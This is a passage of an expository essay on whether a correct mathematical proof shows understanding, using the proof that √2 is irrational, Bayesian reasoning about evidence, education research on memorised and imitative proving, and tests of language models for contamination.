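# Whether a correct proof shows mathematical understanding, and how to test for more than memory

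## What a correct proof tells us about its author

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement must be true whenever certain assumptions are true. It starts from those assumptions or from established results, and each later step follows logically from earlier ones. Checking a million numbers does not prove a statement about all numbers, because the statement could still fail for one that wasn't checked.

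Universities have long asked students for proofs in examinations. Researchers now ask the same of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in benchmarks (standard sets of problems for comparing systems). Both use proof production, the writing of a correct proof of a stated claim, as a measure of mathematical competence. But as teachers know, a student can memorize a proof, reproduce it without a mistake, and be unable to answer a single question about it.

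### The square root of 2

The example throughout is the short, standard proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. The square root of 2, written √2, is the positive number whose square is 2. It is about 1.4142 and is the length of the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1. A number is rational if it equals a fraction of two whole numbers and irrational if it does not. Some fractions come very close to √2 (the square of 99/70 is about 2.0002), but none equals it. The proof goes like this.

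1. Suppose that some fraction a/b does equal √2, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Cancel any common factors, so that no whole number larger than 1 divides both a and b. This is always possible, since each cancellation makes the two numbers smaller and positive whole numbers cannot shrink for ever.
2. Square both sides of a/b = √2 to get a²/b² = 2, and multiply by b² to get a² = 2b². So a² is twice a whole number, which means that it is even.
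3. Then a is even as well. Any odd number has the form 2m + 1, and its square is 4m² + 4m + 1, which is one more than an even number and therefore odd. If a were odd, a² would be odd, and it is not.
4. Since a is even, a = 2k for some whole number k. Put this into a² = 2b² to get 4k² = 2b², and halve both sides to get b² = 2k².
5. So b² is even, and b is even for the reason given in step 3.
6. Now 2 divides both a and b, which contradicts step 1. The supposition was false, and no fraction equals √2.

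Aristotle alludes to this argument, and it is still one of the first proofs many mathematics students meet. A student who has to write it in an examination has probably seen it several times. A language model's training text almost certainly contains it many more times.

### Why examiners and AI researchers ask for proofs

Examiners know that some proof questions test memory. British universities use the word "bookwork" for lecture material that an exam asks candidates to reproduce, and the London School of Economics, in its *Examination advice*, tells mathematics students that these parts test how well they have revised. At Queen Mary University of London, the guidance for people who set exams recommends combining recall of definitions, theorems and sometimes proofs with problems where candidates have to apply what they know. On such an exam, the proof that √2 is irrational would be bookwork,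 and the examiner would look to the other questions for evidence of more than memory.

Many AI benchmarks marked only a final answer, usually a number, because a computer can compare it with a key. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) object that models sometimes reach the right answer by bad reasoning, which mathematicians would reject. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) supports this objection. It tested models on short answers and full proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, and found that for most of the models then available, correct short answers did not go along with correct reasoning. A proof at least shows the reasoning, so a grader can find faults in it.

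The best systems now pass this harder test too. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad, a contest in which every answer is a proof. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of five models on the six problems of the 2026 IMO, which appeared after the training data of all five ended. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six. So people who doubt that a correct proof shows understanding can no longer base that doubt on a shortage of correct proofs.

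### Correctness, understanding and other mathematics

People who see a proof as a sign of competence tend to treat three questions as one: whether the proof is correct, whether its author understands it, and whether the author could do other mathematics.

Correctness is a property of the text. The six steps above are equally correct whether a professor writes them, a first-year student writes them or a machine copies them. Correctness can still be hard to judge. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system, built on the Nemotron models, that officially entered the 2026 IMO and scored 30 points out of 42, one above the cutoff for a gold medal. Four of its proofs earned full marks. The official graders gave the other two one point each, although the system's own checker and a separate jury of AI models had both credited them. One way to avoid such errors is to require proofs in Lean,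 a formal language in which a computer checks every step. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) does this for unsolved problems, so any proof accepted there is correct.

Even a careful check of a proof may not show whether its author understands it. In *Mathematical Understanding* (2026), the logician Jeremy Avigad points out that mathematicians often feel they have verified a proof line by line without fully understanding it, and he quotes Henri Poincaré making the same observation in 1908. Avigad proposes treating understanding as a collection of abilities. Philosophers have other accounts, but this one is a good starting point because an examiner can ask someone to demonstrate an ability. Someone who understands the proof that √2 is irrational can justify its steps, adapt it to a related claim, say where it would stop working, and apply the result elsewhere.

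Whether the author could do *other* mathematics is a still broader question. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, argue that a claim of competence covers a whole family of problems, including bigger ones and differently worded ones. No test can include the whole family, so a test can expose a failure but cannot certify the competence. Good results on one test sometimes don't carry over to another. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a reported score of 99.5% on that year's AIME, an American contest with numerical answers. On their own tests, which use bare logical symbols so that remembered mathematics is of little help, it consistently ranked in the bottom half of 24 models. On one proof-writing task it scored 6%, against 22% for OpenAI's o3. Such gaps are common in people too; a student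 may understand everything about √2 and be lost in geometry.

### From the proof to its author

The step from a correct text to an understanding author usually goes by without anyone stating it. Written out, it looks like this.

1. The proof is correct.
2. The author produced it unaided.
3. The author's understanding explains this better than any rival explanation does.
4. So, probably, the author understands the proof.

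This is an inference to the best explanation, like a doctor's inference from symptoms to a disease. It can fail at different points, and *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows two of them. A student does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests, and the tutor concludes that the student has mastered arithmetic. The student then does no better than chance on other instructors' tests. The student may have cheated, which would make premise 2 false. Or the tutor may have reused questions, and the student memorised the answers. In that case the first two premises are true, because the answers were right and the student produced them alone, and only premise 3 fails.

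Examiners can establish the first two premises by ordinary means. Graders and proof checkers check correctness, invigilators keep notes out of the examination hall, and researchers can cut a model off from the web. But "unaided" excludes only help received during the test. A student who learned the √2 proof the night before may still reproduce it from memory, as may a model whose training data contain it. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on premise 3, and the strength of that premise depends on how good the rival explanations are.

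There are at least four ways to produce a correct proof that don't require understanding it. The simplest is recitation, in which the author reproduces a stored proof word for word or nearly so. In imitative proving, the author adapts a remembered proof because the problem looks similar. For example, a student who knows the argument for another square root might just change the numbers. In syntactic proving, the author manipulates definitions and symbols under rules without any example or picture of the objects in mind. Steps 2 and 4 of the √2 proof are easy to produce this way because they are routine algebra. In mechanical search, the author generates many candidate steps or whole proofs and keeps those that pass a check. The Nemotron system found its six olympiad proofs within about 707 million tokens (fragments of words) of generated text.

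Recitation, imitation, symbol manipulation and search are all compatible with understanding. A professor who writes the √2 proof on a blackboard for the thirtieth time is reciting it, but still understands it. These processes threaten premise 3 only when they occur without understanding and produce a proof that looks the same as one written with it.

A student can give the expected words without understanding them, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, calls "guessing the teacher's password" in his essay *Guessing the Teacher's Password*. In his example, a metal plate beside a radiator is warmer on the side facing away, and a teacher asks the class why. A student offers a phrase heard in class: "because of heat conduction?" Yudkowsky argues that the student is guessing what the teacher wants to hear rather than forming a hypothesis about the plate, since heat conduction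 would not lead anyone to expect the far side to be warmer. His test for a real belief is whether it affects what a person expects to happen, and a password affects only what the person says. "Both numbers are even, which is a contradiction" can be a password too, but it is harder to spot because it is longer and comes at the end of a correct argument.

### How much an answer is worth

Probability theory gives a way to say how strong premise 3 is in a particular case. Take two hypotheses: either the author understands the proof, or the author has only memory to go on. Before seeing an answer, a teacher gives these some odds. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, then says:

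posterior odds = prior odds × P(answer given understanding) / P(answer given memory only)

Here P stands for probability, and the prior and posterior odds are the odds before and after seeing the answer. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the answer is as evidence.

Suppose a student's examination answer is a correct proof that √2 is irrational. A student who understands the proof writes it correctly with probability 0.9, say, allowing for the odd slip, and so does a student who has only memorised it. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the answer doesn't change the odds that the student understands the proof. A teacher who thought the odds were even before the examination should still think so afterwards. These numbers are illustrative, but the result holds whenever the two probabilities are equal, and for a famous proof they may well be close.

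Now suppose the teacher adds a probe, a follow-up question that a student who understands has a 0.8 probability of answering correctly and a student who only remembers has a 0.1 probability. The ratio is 8, so even odds become 8 to 1, or a probability of about 89%. A more sceptical teacher who began at 1 to 4 (20%) ends at 2 to 1 (67%). The probe is harder than the original question even for students who understand, who miss it one time in five. But it is far better evidence, because the strength of the evidence depends on how much the two groups' chances of answering correctly differ.

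The figure of 0.1 is the weakest assumption, because it describes only people who recite, and others who do not understand may do better. Suppose that of the students who do not understand, four in five are reciters who get the probe right with probability 0.1, and one in five are skilful imitators who get it right with probability 0.7. Their overall probability of success is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22, and the ratio drops from 8 to about 3.6. Contamination, the presence of a test problem or its solution in what a student studied or a system trained on, can lower the ratio further. Once the model answer to the probe circulates, reciters can learn that too, and the ratio falls back towards 1. A teacher who uses two probes can multiply their ratios to get 8 × 8 = 64 only if a memory that covers one question is no more likely than usual to cover the other.

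Such numbers are also hard to obtain. To measure how often people who understand get a probe right, a researcher first has to identify people who understand without relying on the same probe. In practice, teachers estimate these probabilities from experience. The formula makes clear which two quantities they are estimating, but it does not improve their estimates.

### Competence and performance

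The same formula applies to wrong answers. With the figures above, a student who understands fails the probe with probability 0.2, and a student who only remembers fails it with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio for a failure is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, which lowers even odds of understanding to 2 to 9, a probability of 18%. A failure is strong evidence against understanding, but nearly one in five students who fail do understand.

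Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when asked to show it. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction for language. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows how to conjugate "swim" but has slipped. Babies, too, know something about gravity, since in experiments they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, but they still drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

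Someone can perform well without being competent, or be competent and still perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the examples of a student who passes by cheating and a student who knows the material but fails from anxiety. They also describe someone who cannot solve a problem in their head but solves it at once with pen and paper. For machines, they define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, which avoids assuming that a machine knows things as people do. On their view, a giant table of memorised sums would not count as competence at addition, because it cannot be used for a sum that is not in the table. A general method would count, even if no human uses it.

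Language models, like people who are nervous or make a slip, can fail for reasons other than a lack of understanding. They have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry", which Grzankowski and colleagues attribute to the model receiving the word as a few chunks rather than as individual letters. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often write proofs containing a false step which the same models reject when they see it on its own. That failure alone doesn't show whether the models made a slip, like "swimmed", or have a patchy grasp of the rule.

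Changing the wording of a problem can change whether a model solves it. Jiang and Zhai told models who stood directly in front of whom in a line of people, shuffled the statements, and asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. They then asked again with some statements reworded, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy". With 1,024 people in the line, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 77.5% of the original questions right, but it got both versions right only 56.8% of the time. Across all line lengths, replacing "front" and "behind" with "left" and "right" cut its accuracy on the original questions from 93.1% to 70.9%, while a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, improved, although the rule for ordering the line was the same. An examiner who used only one pair of words would have overrated or underrated these models, depending on the pair.

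So a single result is weak evidence either way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against treating one pass as proof of a capacity or one failure as proof of its absence. When a failure is doubtful, the examiner can remove the likely obstacle and ask again. Suppose a student is so anxious that even with full understanding the chance of failing the probe is 0.6. The likelihood ratio for a failure is then 0.6/0.9, which lowers a 50% probability of understanding to 40% instead of 18%. If the same student then gets a quiet room, plain wording and ten more minutes, a second failure is stronger evidence. Firestone gives the example of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, and because speech was no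 longer an obstacle, it became much more reasonable to conclude that he lacked the competence.

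## Ways to produce a correct proof without understanding it

People can produce a correct proof by recitation, imitation, symbol manipulation or search, and what they can do afterwards depends on which method they used. Someone who has only memorised the proof that √2 is irrational probably won't be able to prove the same of √3, while a good imitator often will.

### Recitation

Schoenfeld (1988), in *When Good Teaching Leads to Bad Results*, describes a class in which students could do well by recitation. He and his assistants followed twenty tenth-graders (aged about 15 or 16) in a geometry class in upstate New York through the 1983–84 school year, visiting at least once a week. The class was a success by the usual measures. It was orderly, the teacher was competent and well liked, and the students scored in the top 15% on the statewide Regents examination.

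The state curriculum contained a dozen "required" proofs, which students were told to memorize. One of them appeared on the examination and was worth 10 points out of 100. Other questions also called for proof skills, but a student could earn those 10 points by reproducing a memorized proof without understanding it.

Students had to write proofs in two columns, with numbered statements on the left and a reason for each on the right. Students can memorise the reasons along with the statements, so giving correct reasons doesn't rule out recitation. The format also took up a lot of attention. In one videotaped lesson, the class discussed students' blackboard work for 37 minutes and spent 22 of them on its form. In other recordings, high school and college students solved a proof problem in two or three minutes, then took ten or fifteen more to write it up "properly".

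Schoenfeld also gave a questionnaire to this class and to 210 students in eleven others. Students rated statements from 1 ("very true") to 4 ("not at all true"). They agreed that school mathematics is mostly facts and procedures to memorise, with an average rating of 1.75, the third strongest agreement among seventy items. They thought that someone who understands the material should solve a typical homework problem in about 2 minutes, and that it was reasonable to decide a problem was impossible after about 12 minutes. They also agreed, with an average rating of 1.99, that doing geometry proofs gave them a better understanding of mathematical thinking. Schoenfeld suspects that they were repeating what their teachers believed, because they didn't work on problems as if it were true. In his earlier interviews, nearly a third of a group of college students proved a geometrical result and then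 made guesses that contradicted it.

The study shows that students in a successful class can learn under conditions that reward recitation and come to see mathematics as something to memorise. Schoenfeld did not test how many of the twenty understood the required proof they wrote in the examination, and some may have understood it well.

A reciter can repeat the proof and answer any question whose answer is part of the stored text, but has nothing from which to rebuild a forgotten step. The teacher in Schoenfeld's class warned students not to memorise blindly, because anyone who forgot a step would be in trouble. If a student who understands the √2 proof forgets step 3, the reason why a must be even if a² is, they can notice the gap, try squaring an odd number and rebuild the step. Schoenfeld also recalls the opposite case, a probability instructor who could never remember the formula in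 the binomial theorem and derived it in front of the class.

### Memorising on the way to understanding

Memorising still has a place in learning mathematics. Lithner (2012), in *Learning Mathematics by Creative or Imitative Reasoning*, blames rote learning for many of students' difficulties but says it is not a problem in itself. Students cannot reconstruct every mathematical idea, and some ideas are too hard to understand fully when students first need them. He objects to teaching dominated by rote learning, because students do not learn to solve unfamiliar problems that way.

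Skycak, in *Should Students be Asked to Regurgitate Known Proofs?*, makes a stronger case for rehearsal by comparing mathematics students with musicians. Musicians improvise with techniques they have mastered, but they learn new ones by rehearsing and analysing difficult pieces by other people. Similarly, a student might use proof by induction freely and still need to imitate the proof of the fundamental theorem of calculus. Skycak wants students to analyse the proofs they imitate, for example by looking for an error in a given proof, because someone who only imitates won't know how to adapt a technique or when to use it.

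This is an analogy and some advice, with no data behind it, but it fits the √2 proof rather well. Few people would think to start with a fraction in lowest terms and later show that it isn't. Most students see the trick in someone else's proof, go over it several times, and only later find it natural enough to use themselves.

Lithner describes a related experiment in which students saw a row of four squares made from 13 matches and had to work out how many matches six squares would need. One group also got the formula y = 3x + 1, where x is the number of squares, and a worked example. The other group had to find a method without the formula or example. A week later both groups, which the researchers had matched on basic cognitive tests, took the same test. In the preliminary analysis, the students who had found their own method gave more correct answers and answered faster. Tomas Bergqvist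 and Norqvist, in *Creative and algorithmic reasoning* (2022), report similar results from several studies in the same research programme. But when they examined how ten university students solved the test tasks, they found more or less the same strategies whichever way the students had practised.

These studies used exercises with formulas, not proofs, and ten students is a small sample. Still, they suggest that copying a template is usually the worse way to learn, though they don't show that people who start that way never come to understand the material. So a teacher who finds out that a student once memorized the √2 proof can't conclude that the student doesn't understand it now.

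### Imitative proving

Lithner offers a framework for classifying the reasoning students use on mathematical tasks. He counts any line of thought that leads to an answer as reasoning, even if it is unsound. Reasoning is imitative if the student recalls a complete answer and writes it down (memorised reasoning), or recalls a procedure and applies it to the new data (algorithmic reasoning). Reciting a proof is memorised reasoning, and imitative proving is close to algorithmic reasoning.

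Lithner calls reasoning creative if it meets three conditions. First, it must be new to the person, or a reconstruction of reasoning they had forgotten. Second, the person must have arguments for why the method or conclusion is right or at least plausible. Third, those arguments must rest on the mathematical properties that matter in the problem. For example, a student who says that 9/15 is larger than 2/3 because 9 and 15 are larger than 2 and 3 fails the third condition. The argument relies on a surface property, the size of the separate numbers, when the property that matters is the quotient, which is 0.6 for 9/15 and about 0.67 for 2/3. Creative reasoning in this sense requires no special talent, and a child who works out the matchstick rule without help is doing it.

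Surface properties also lead imitators to the wrong procedure. Lithner mentions students who, when asked for the maximum of a second-degree polynomial, set the polynomial equal to zero because that is what they usually do with one.

With proofs, imitation can get a long way before it goes wrong. Take a student who knows the √2 proof and has to show that √3 is irrational. The obvious move is to change the 2s to 3s and "even" to "divisible by 3". The student still starts with a fraction in lowest terms, gets a² = 3b², writes a = 3k, deduces b² = 3k² and reaches the contradiction. Only step 3 needs real work. In the original it relies on every odd number having the form 2m + 1, but a number that isn't divisible by 3 can have the form 3m + 1 or 3m + 2, so there are now two squares to check:

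(3m + 1)² = 9m² + 6m + 1

(3m + 2)² = 9m² + 12m + 4

If 3 divides a², then 3 divides a, because any other a has the form 3m + 1 or 3m + 2, and the squares of both are one more than a multiple of 3. A student imitating a proof may check only 3m + 1 and leave a gap in the proof. Another may assert the step without proving it, and a lenient grader could give that full marks.

Fukawa-Connelly (2005), in *Thoughts on learning advanced mathematics*, saw a more literal imitation in a university algebra class. The lecturer had proved that the powers of 7 under multiplication have the same structure as the integers under addition. He then assigned similar exercises, and one student got the same problem with 10 in place of 7. The student went to the board, where the lecturer's proof was still written, drew a 1 in front of each 7 and rounded the 7 into a 0.

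The edited proof was correct because the argument doesn't depend on anything special about 7. But the same edit would have produced a false proof for the number 1, because every power of 1 is 1, so different whole numbers would no longer correspond to different powers. The student may have known this, but nobody could tell from what was on the board.

Fukawa-Connelly also reports a case from Keith Weber's research in which a student was asked about her proof. The student, called Erica, had followed her instructor's examples to prove that the sequence (n − 1)/n, which begins 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, converges to 1. She could not explain why her proof established this, and her later comments showed that she understood very little about limits. Erica is only one student, but following examples clearly explains her correct proof better than understanding does.

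Lecturers sometimes make imitation easier than they intend. Fukawa-Connelly watched a class whose homework was to show that two number systems, one built from √2 and one from √3, have different structures. When some students had trouble, the lecturer suggested writing √2 = a + b√3 with a and b rational, squaring both sides and solving for √3, which would then have to be rational. Her suggestion contained most of the proof, so the students only had to put her words into symbols.

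### How far imitation goes in examinations

Ewa Bergqvist used Lithner's framework to classify the questions in 16 final examinations from introductory calculus courses at four Swedish universities. Students could answer 70% of the questions by imitation alone, and they could pass 15 of the 16 examinations without any creative reasoning.

In *A study of creative reasoning opportunities in assessments in undergraduate calculus courses*, Mac an Bhaird, Nolan and colleagues (2017) compare this result with counts from other countries. In two first-year courses at British universities, 71.2% of examination questions needed only routine procedures or material the students had already seen. In 150 American examinations in first-semester calculus, 85% of the tasks asked students to recall facts or apply procedures. The studies used different classification schemes, so the percentages are only roughly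 comparable. In Oxford's first-year pure mathematics papers, by contrast, 54.1% of the marks were for questions in which students had to build mathematical arguments from conceptual knowledge.

To classify a question with Lithner's framework, a researcher writes out a solution and then looks through the lecture notes, textbook and homework for examples a student could have copied. If there are similar enough examples, the question counts as imitative. The same question can therefore count differently in different courses. Proving that √2 is irrational, for example, is imitative if the lecturer proved it in class and creative if the students have never seen it.

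Bergqvist's method doesn't involve reading students' answers, so the 70% is the share of questions that students could have answered by imitation, though many may have answered them with understanding. Calculus examinations also consist mostly of calculations, and the figure might be different for examinations made up of proofs. Even so, it means that a pass in almost any of those courses was weak evidence of anything beyond imitation.

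Bergqvist found in *University Mathematics Teachers' Views on the Required Reasoning* (2012) that university teachers thought exams with less imitation would be too difficult and too many students would fail.

### Copies and near copies in language models

A researcher who searches a textbook for worked examples similar to an exam question is checking for contamination, a term used mainly for AI systems. For a language model, the researcher would have to search the training data, which is enormous and usually accessible only to the developer.

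A language model writes one token at a time. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program picks one. Training consists of giving the model stretches of real text and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that came next becomes more probable. If the same passage appears many times, these adjustments add up, and the model becomes likely to follow the opening of the passage with the rest of it. The model retains the wording of the √2 proof only as a tendency of this kind in its weights, not as a stored file.

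A hypothetical example shows why near copies are common. Suppose a model has memorized a 300-token proof and gives each correct next token a probability of 0.999. If the program samples tokens from the model's probabilities, it reproduces the whole proof word for word with probability 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. If each token's probability is 0.99 instead, this falls to about 5%. The model may still write the same argument nearly every time, but with "assume" for "suppose", or p/q for a/b. A researcher who looked only for exact copies would then miss most of these recitations.

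If the developer has released the training data, researchers can search it for long runs of words that also occur in a test problem. This finds exact copies but misses translations and rewordings. Without the data, they have to infer from the model's behaviour whether the problem was in it. They can give the model the first half of a problem and see whether it supplies the second half, including details that nobody could guess. They can also compare the probability the model assigns to the original wording with the probabilities it assigns to equally natural paraphrases. A much higher probability for the original suggests that it was in the training data. A third test is to compare the model's scores on problems published before and after its training data ended.

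Tests for contamination can mislead. A model that can't complete a problem's text may still have learned its solution from the training data, and a model may do better on older problems simply because they are easier. Using newly written or unpublished problems avoids much of this trouble. Even proven contamination shows only that the model could have recited the solution from memory.

Researchers can also disguise a familiar proof by changing its vocabulary. *An in-depth human study of the mathematical reasoning abilities* (Dias-Alexiou, Marrese-Taylor and Matsuo, 2025) uses proofs that models have most likely seen in training and tests whether the models can recognise the same structure under different names. For the √2 proof, an examiner might call even numbers "blue" and fractions "slopes", then ask for a proof that no slope has a square equal to 2. This removes the usual phrases without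 changing the mathematics. A model that succeeded only with the usual names would be depending on the wording. One that succeeded with both might still have translated the question back and recited the standard proof, but it would first have had to recognise the structure of the problem, which a model that can only recite cannot do.

### Search with a proof checker

A program can also use trial and error to find a proof it has never stored. It needs a list of possible steps and a checker such as Lean, which tracks the current goal and what the program has established so far. The program proposes steps until the checker accepts one, then continues from the new position. When it gets stuck, it returns to an earlier position and tries a different step. It stops when it completes the proof or runs out of time.

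The checker tests whether a step is legal, not whether it is useful. Once the program has reached a² = 2b², it could add 1 to both sides, multiply both sides by b, or conclude that a² is even. All three steps are legal, but only the last advances the √2 proof. If there are ten legal steps at every point, a six-step proof is one of a million possible sequences, and a twenty-step proof is one of 10²⁰. Blind search therefore works only for short proofs. Practical systems use hand-written rules or a trained model to rank the possible steps, then try the most promising ones first.

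Weber wrote a program of this general kind for abstract algebra, without a modern proof checker. Fukawa-Connelly reports that Weber gave it an incomplete set of definitions and theorems, to imitate what a student might remember, and had it work forward from the hypothesis to the conclusion. It proved 13 of 16 statements that have proofs of this form, which would be a good mark in many courses. It was unsuited to proofs by contradiction, so it would have been no use for proving that √2 is irrational. Weber also taught students to follow the same procedure without thinking, and they could expect about the same success.

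If a reliable checker accepts a proof and the formal statement matches what its author intended, the theorem is true. How strongly the proof indicates that the author understands it depends largely on the number of attempts. Suppose an author without understanding has a 0.001 chance of producing an acceptable proof per attempt, and an author with understanding has a 0.9 chance. A proof on the first attempt then has a likelihood ratio of 900 in favour of understanding. But if the author without understanding can make 5,000 independent attempts and submit any proof that passes, their chance of success is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The likelihood ratio for an identical proof would then be about 1.

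A program that searches blindly also learns nothing from the proofs it finds. After proving that √2 is irrational, it would start on √3 from the beginning, and the only justification for having considered whether a is even would be that the step worked. A program that ranks possible steps well may find the proof after a few dozen tries instead of millions, and then something in the ranking reflects how such problems work. Mathematicians also search, trying steps and abandoning most of them. Knowing that an author found a proof by search therefore tells us little about whether the author understands it, unless we also know how the author chose what to try.

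### Syntactic proving

The students who followed Weber's procedure were manipulating definitions and symbols according to rules. After observing 176 proof attempts, Weber distinguished this from two other ways of working in *A Framework for Describing the Processes That Undergraduates Use to Construct Proofs* (2004). Some undergraduates work procedurally, following a template as Erica did. Others work semantically, using examples, diagrams or other pictures of the objects to decide what to write.

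Alcock and Weber (2008), in *Referential and Syntactic Approaches to Proving*, interviewed eleven students near the end of an American university course that introduces proof. Six regularly used examples, one was less consistent, and four did not use an example on any of the tasks unless the interviewer asked for one. One of these four, Carla, had just got an A in her midterm.

In one task, Carla had to prove that an increasing function defined for all real numbers has no global maximum. A function is increasing if f(x) is greater than f(y) whenever x is greater than y, and it has a global maximum if there is a number c at which its value is greater than at every other number. Carla started writing at once. She took the words "there is no" as a cue to use proof by contradiction, so she supposed that there was such a c and wrote down the definition of an increasing function. After a pause,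 she took a number greater than c. The function's value there had to be greater than f(c), which contradicted the assumption. Few of the other students produced anything as efficient or complete.

But Carla thought her proof was "a bit flaky". She had worked "systematically, without being able to imagine what's going on", and had not pictured a single function. "I don't trust examples," she told the interviewer. She said she always got zero on exam questions that asked for a counterexample, though these were usually the easiest, because she tried to disprove the statement in general terms instead.

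This can go wrong, as it did in another task, where students had to decide whether a relation between functions was an equivalence relation. Two functions were related if they had the same value for at least one input. One requirement is that whenever f is related to g and g to h, f is also related to h. Carla wrote, in effect, that f(x) = g(x) and g(x) = h(x), so f(x) = h(x), and concluded that the requirement held. It doesn't, because f and g may agree at one input and g and h at another. Suppose there are only two inputs, and f has the values 0 and 0, g has 0 and 1, and h has 1 and 1. Then f agrees with g at the first input and g agrees with h at the second, but f and h don't agree at either.

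Using examples does not always prevent this mistake. Brad, a student in the same course who used examples on every task, made a similar error here. His example had two functions, and the failure only appears with three. On the proof about increasing functions, he could see that the statement was true because for any number there is a larger one with a larger value, but he couldn't turn this into an argument with the variables in the right places. An examiner who saw only the written proofs would have rated Carla well above Brad on that question, and would not have learned that Brad understood the part Carla found flaky.

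A skilled syntactic prover can do more with a new problem than a reciter or an imitator. Carla didn't need to have seen a similar theorem, as long as she had the definitions and could guess the form of the proof. She had trouble finding counterexamples and feeling sure of what she had proved.

### Whether skilled syntactic proving is a kind of understanding

Carla had some understanding of the mathematics. She could justify the steps of her proof about increasing functions, and when the interviewer asked for examples, she produced suitable ones, x and x³, without much trouble. She said that she often used examples to read other people's proofs, but she mostly lacked the habit of using them to write her own. Some great mathematicians may have worked in a similar way without anyone doubting that they understood their subject. Alcock and Weber mention Poincaré's description of Charles Hermite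 as a logical thinker who never used geometrical images in mathematical conversation, unlike Bernhard Riemann, who relied on them.

Still, Alcock and Weber doubt that syntactic work alone would be enough for a student to write a wide range of proofs in a more advanced subject, where there are too many possible deductions and the definitions give less guidance about which to make. This is their judgement, which their study of eleven students in an introductory course could not test.

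Isaac, a student Weber described in 2009, seems to be evidence on the other side. He was highly successful, preferred to work with symbols, and could produce the counterexamples that Carla could not. He would transform a statement symbolically into an equivalent one and then construct a counterexample to that. Weber called this syntactic proving. Alcock and Inglis, in *Representation Systems and Undergraduate Proof Production*, disagree, mainly about the definition. Weber counts a proof as syntactic if its author works *predominantly* with the formal language of proof, while they require the author to work *entirely* within it. On their definition, Isaac stopped working syntactically as soon as he wrote down a particular example.

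Alcock and Inglis have a good argument for a strict definition, which is that a student might spend an hour on symbols and thirty seconds on one example that suggests the whole proof, and a measure of time would label that work syntactic. Under the strict definition, Isaac shows that someone can rely on symbols for nearly everything and still get from them to the objects when necessary, but not that symbols alone are enough for counterexamples. All of this evidence comes from a handful of case studies, and Alcock and Inglis call the lack of large datasets a serious weakness.

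A skilled strict syntactic prover could justify every step of the √2 proof and say which assumption each step uses. They could also adapt the proof correctly to √3, because working from the definition of divisibility would produce both cases, 3m + 1 and 3m + 2. These abilities cover a large part of what Avigad's list would require. The prover might still not know that the theorem is about the diagonal of a square, or that fractions come as close to √2 as anyone likes without reaching it.

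## What it is to understand a proof

A reader can verify all six steps of the √2 proof and still wonder why it starts by cancelling common factors, since nothing uses this until step 6. In the 1908 passage that Avigad quotes, Henri Poincaré wrote that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in one order rather than another, and that until they see this the steps seem "engendered by caprice". The √2 proof cancels common factors in step 1 because step 6 would not be a contradiction otherwise.

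### Two proofs about sums of squares

Avigad uses a theorem with two proofs to show how much a proof can offer beyond correctness. The theorem is that if two numbers are each a sum of two integer squares, so is their product. For example, the Greek mathematician Diophantus noticed that 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and that their product, 65, is a sum of two squares in two ways, 7² + 4² and 8² + 1².

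One proof uses only school algebra. Let x = a² + b² and y = c² + d². Then:

xy = a²c² + b²d² + a²d² + b²c²

= (a²c² − 2abcd + b²d²) + (a²d² + 2abcd + b²c²)

= (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

With a = 2, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 2, this gives 65 = 4² + 7². The proof is complete, but it depends on subtracting 2abcd and adding it back, for no visible reason except that it works. Avigad says the proof leaves the result mysterious.

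The other proof uses a square root of −1, written i. Adding a whole-number multiple of i to an integer gives a Gaussian integer, a + bi. Since −i is also a square root of −1 and obeys the same rules, a correct calculation stays correct if we replace i by −i throughout. Write α for a + bi and α′ for a − bi, its conjugate. Then the conjugate of a product αβ is α′β′. Define the norm of α as N(α) = αα′. Multiplying out gives:

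N(α) = (a + bi)(a − bi) = a² − b²i² = a² + b²

So every norm is a sum of two squares, and every sum of two squares is a norm. Norms also multiply:

N(αβ) = αβ · α′β′ = αα′ · ββ′ = N(α)N(β)

If x = N(α) and y = N(β), then xy = N(αβ), which is a sum of two squares.

This proof shows where the algebraic formula comes from. The product of a + bi and c + di is (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, and its two parts are the numbers that the algebraic proof squares. It also explains why 65 can be written as a sum of two squares in two ways. Since 13 is the norm of both 3 + 2i and 3 − 2i, we can multiply 2 + i by either to get 4 + 7i or 8 − i.

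The idea carries over to √2. Numbers of the form a + b√2 have conjugates a − b√2 and norms a² − 2b², and the norm of a product is again the product of the norms. The norm of 3 + 2√2 is 9 − 8 = 1, and its cube is 99 + 70√2, so 99² − 2 × 70² must also be 1. This is why 99/70 is so close to √2, since a fraction a/b equal to √2 would make a² − 2b² zero, and 1 and −1 are the nonzero integers closest to zero.

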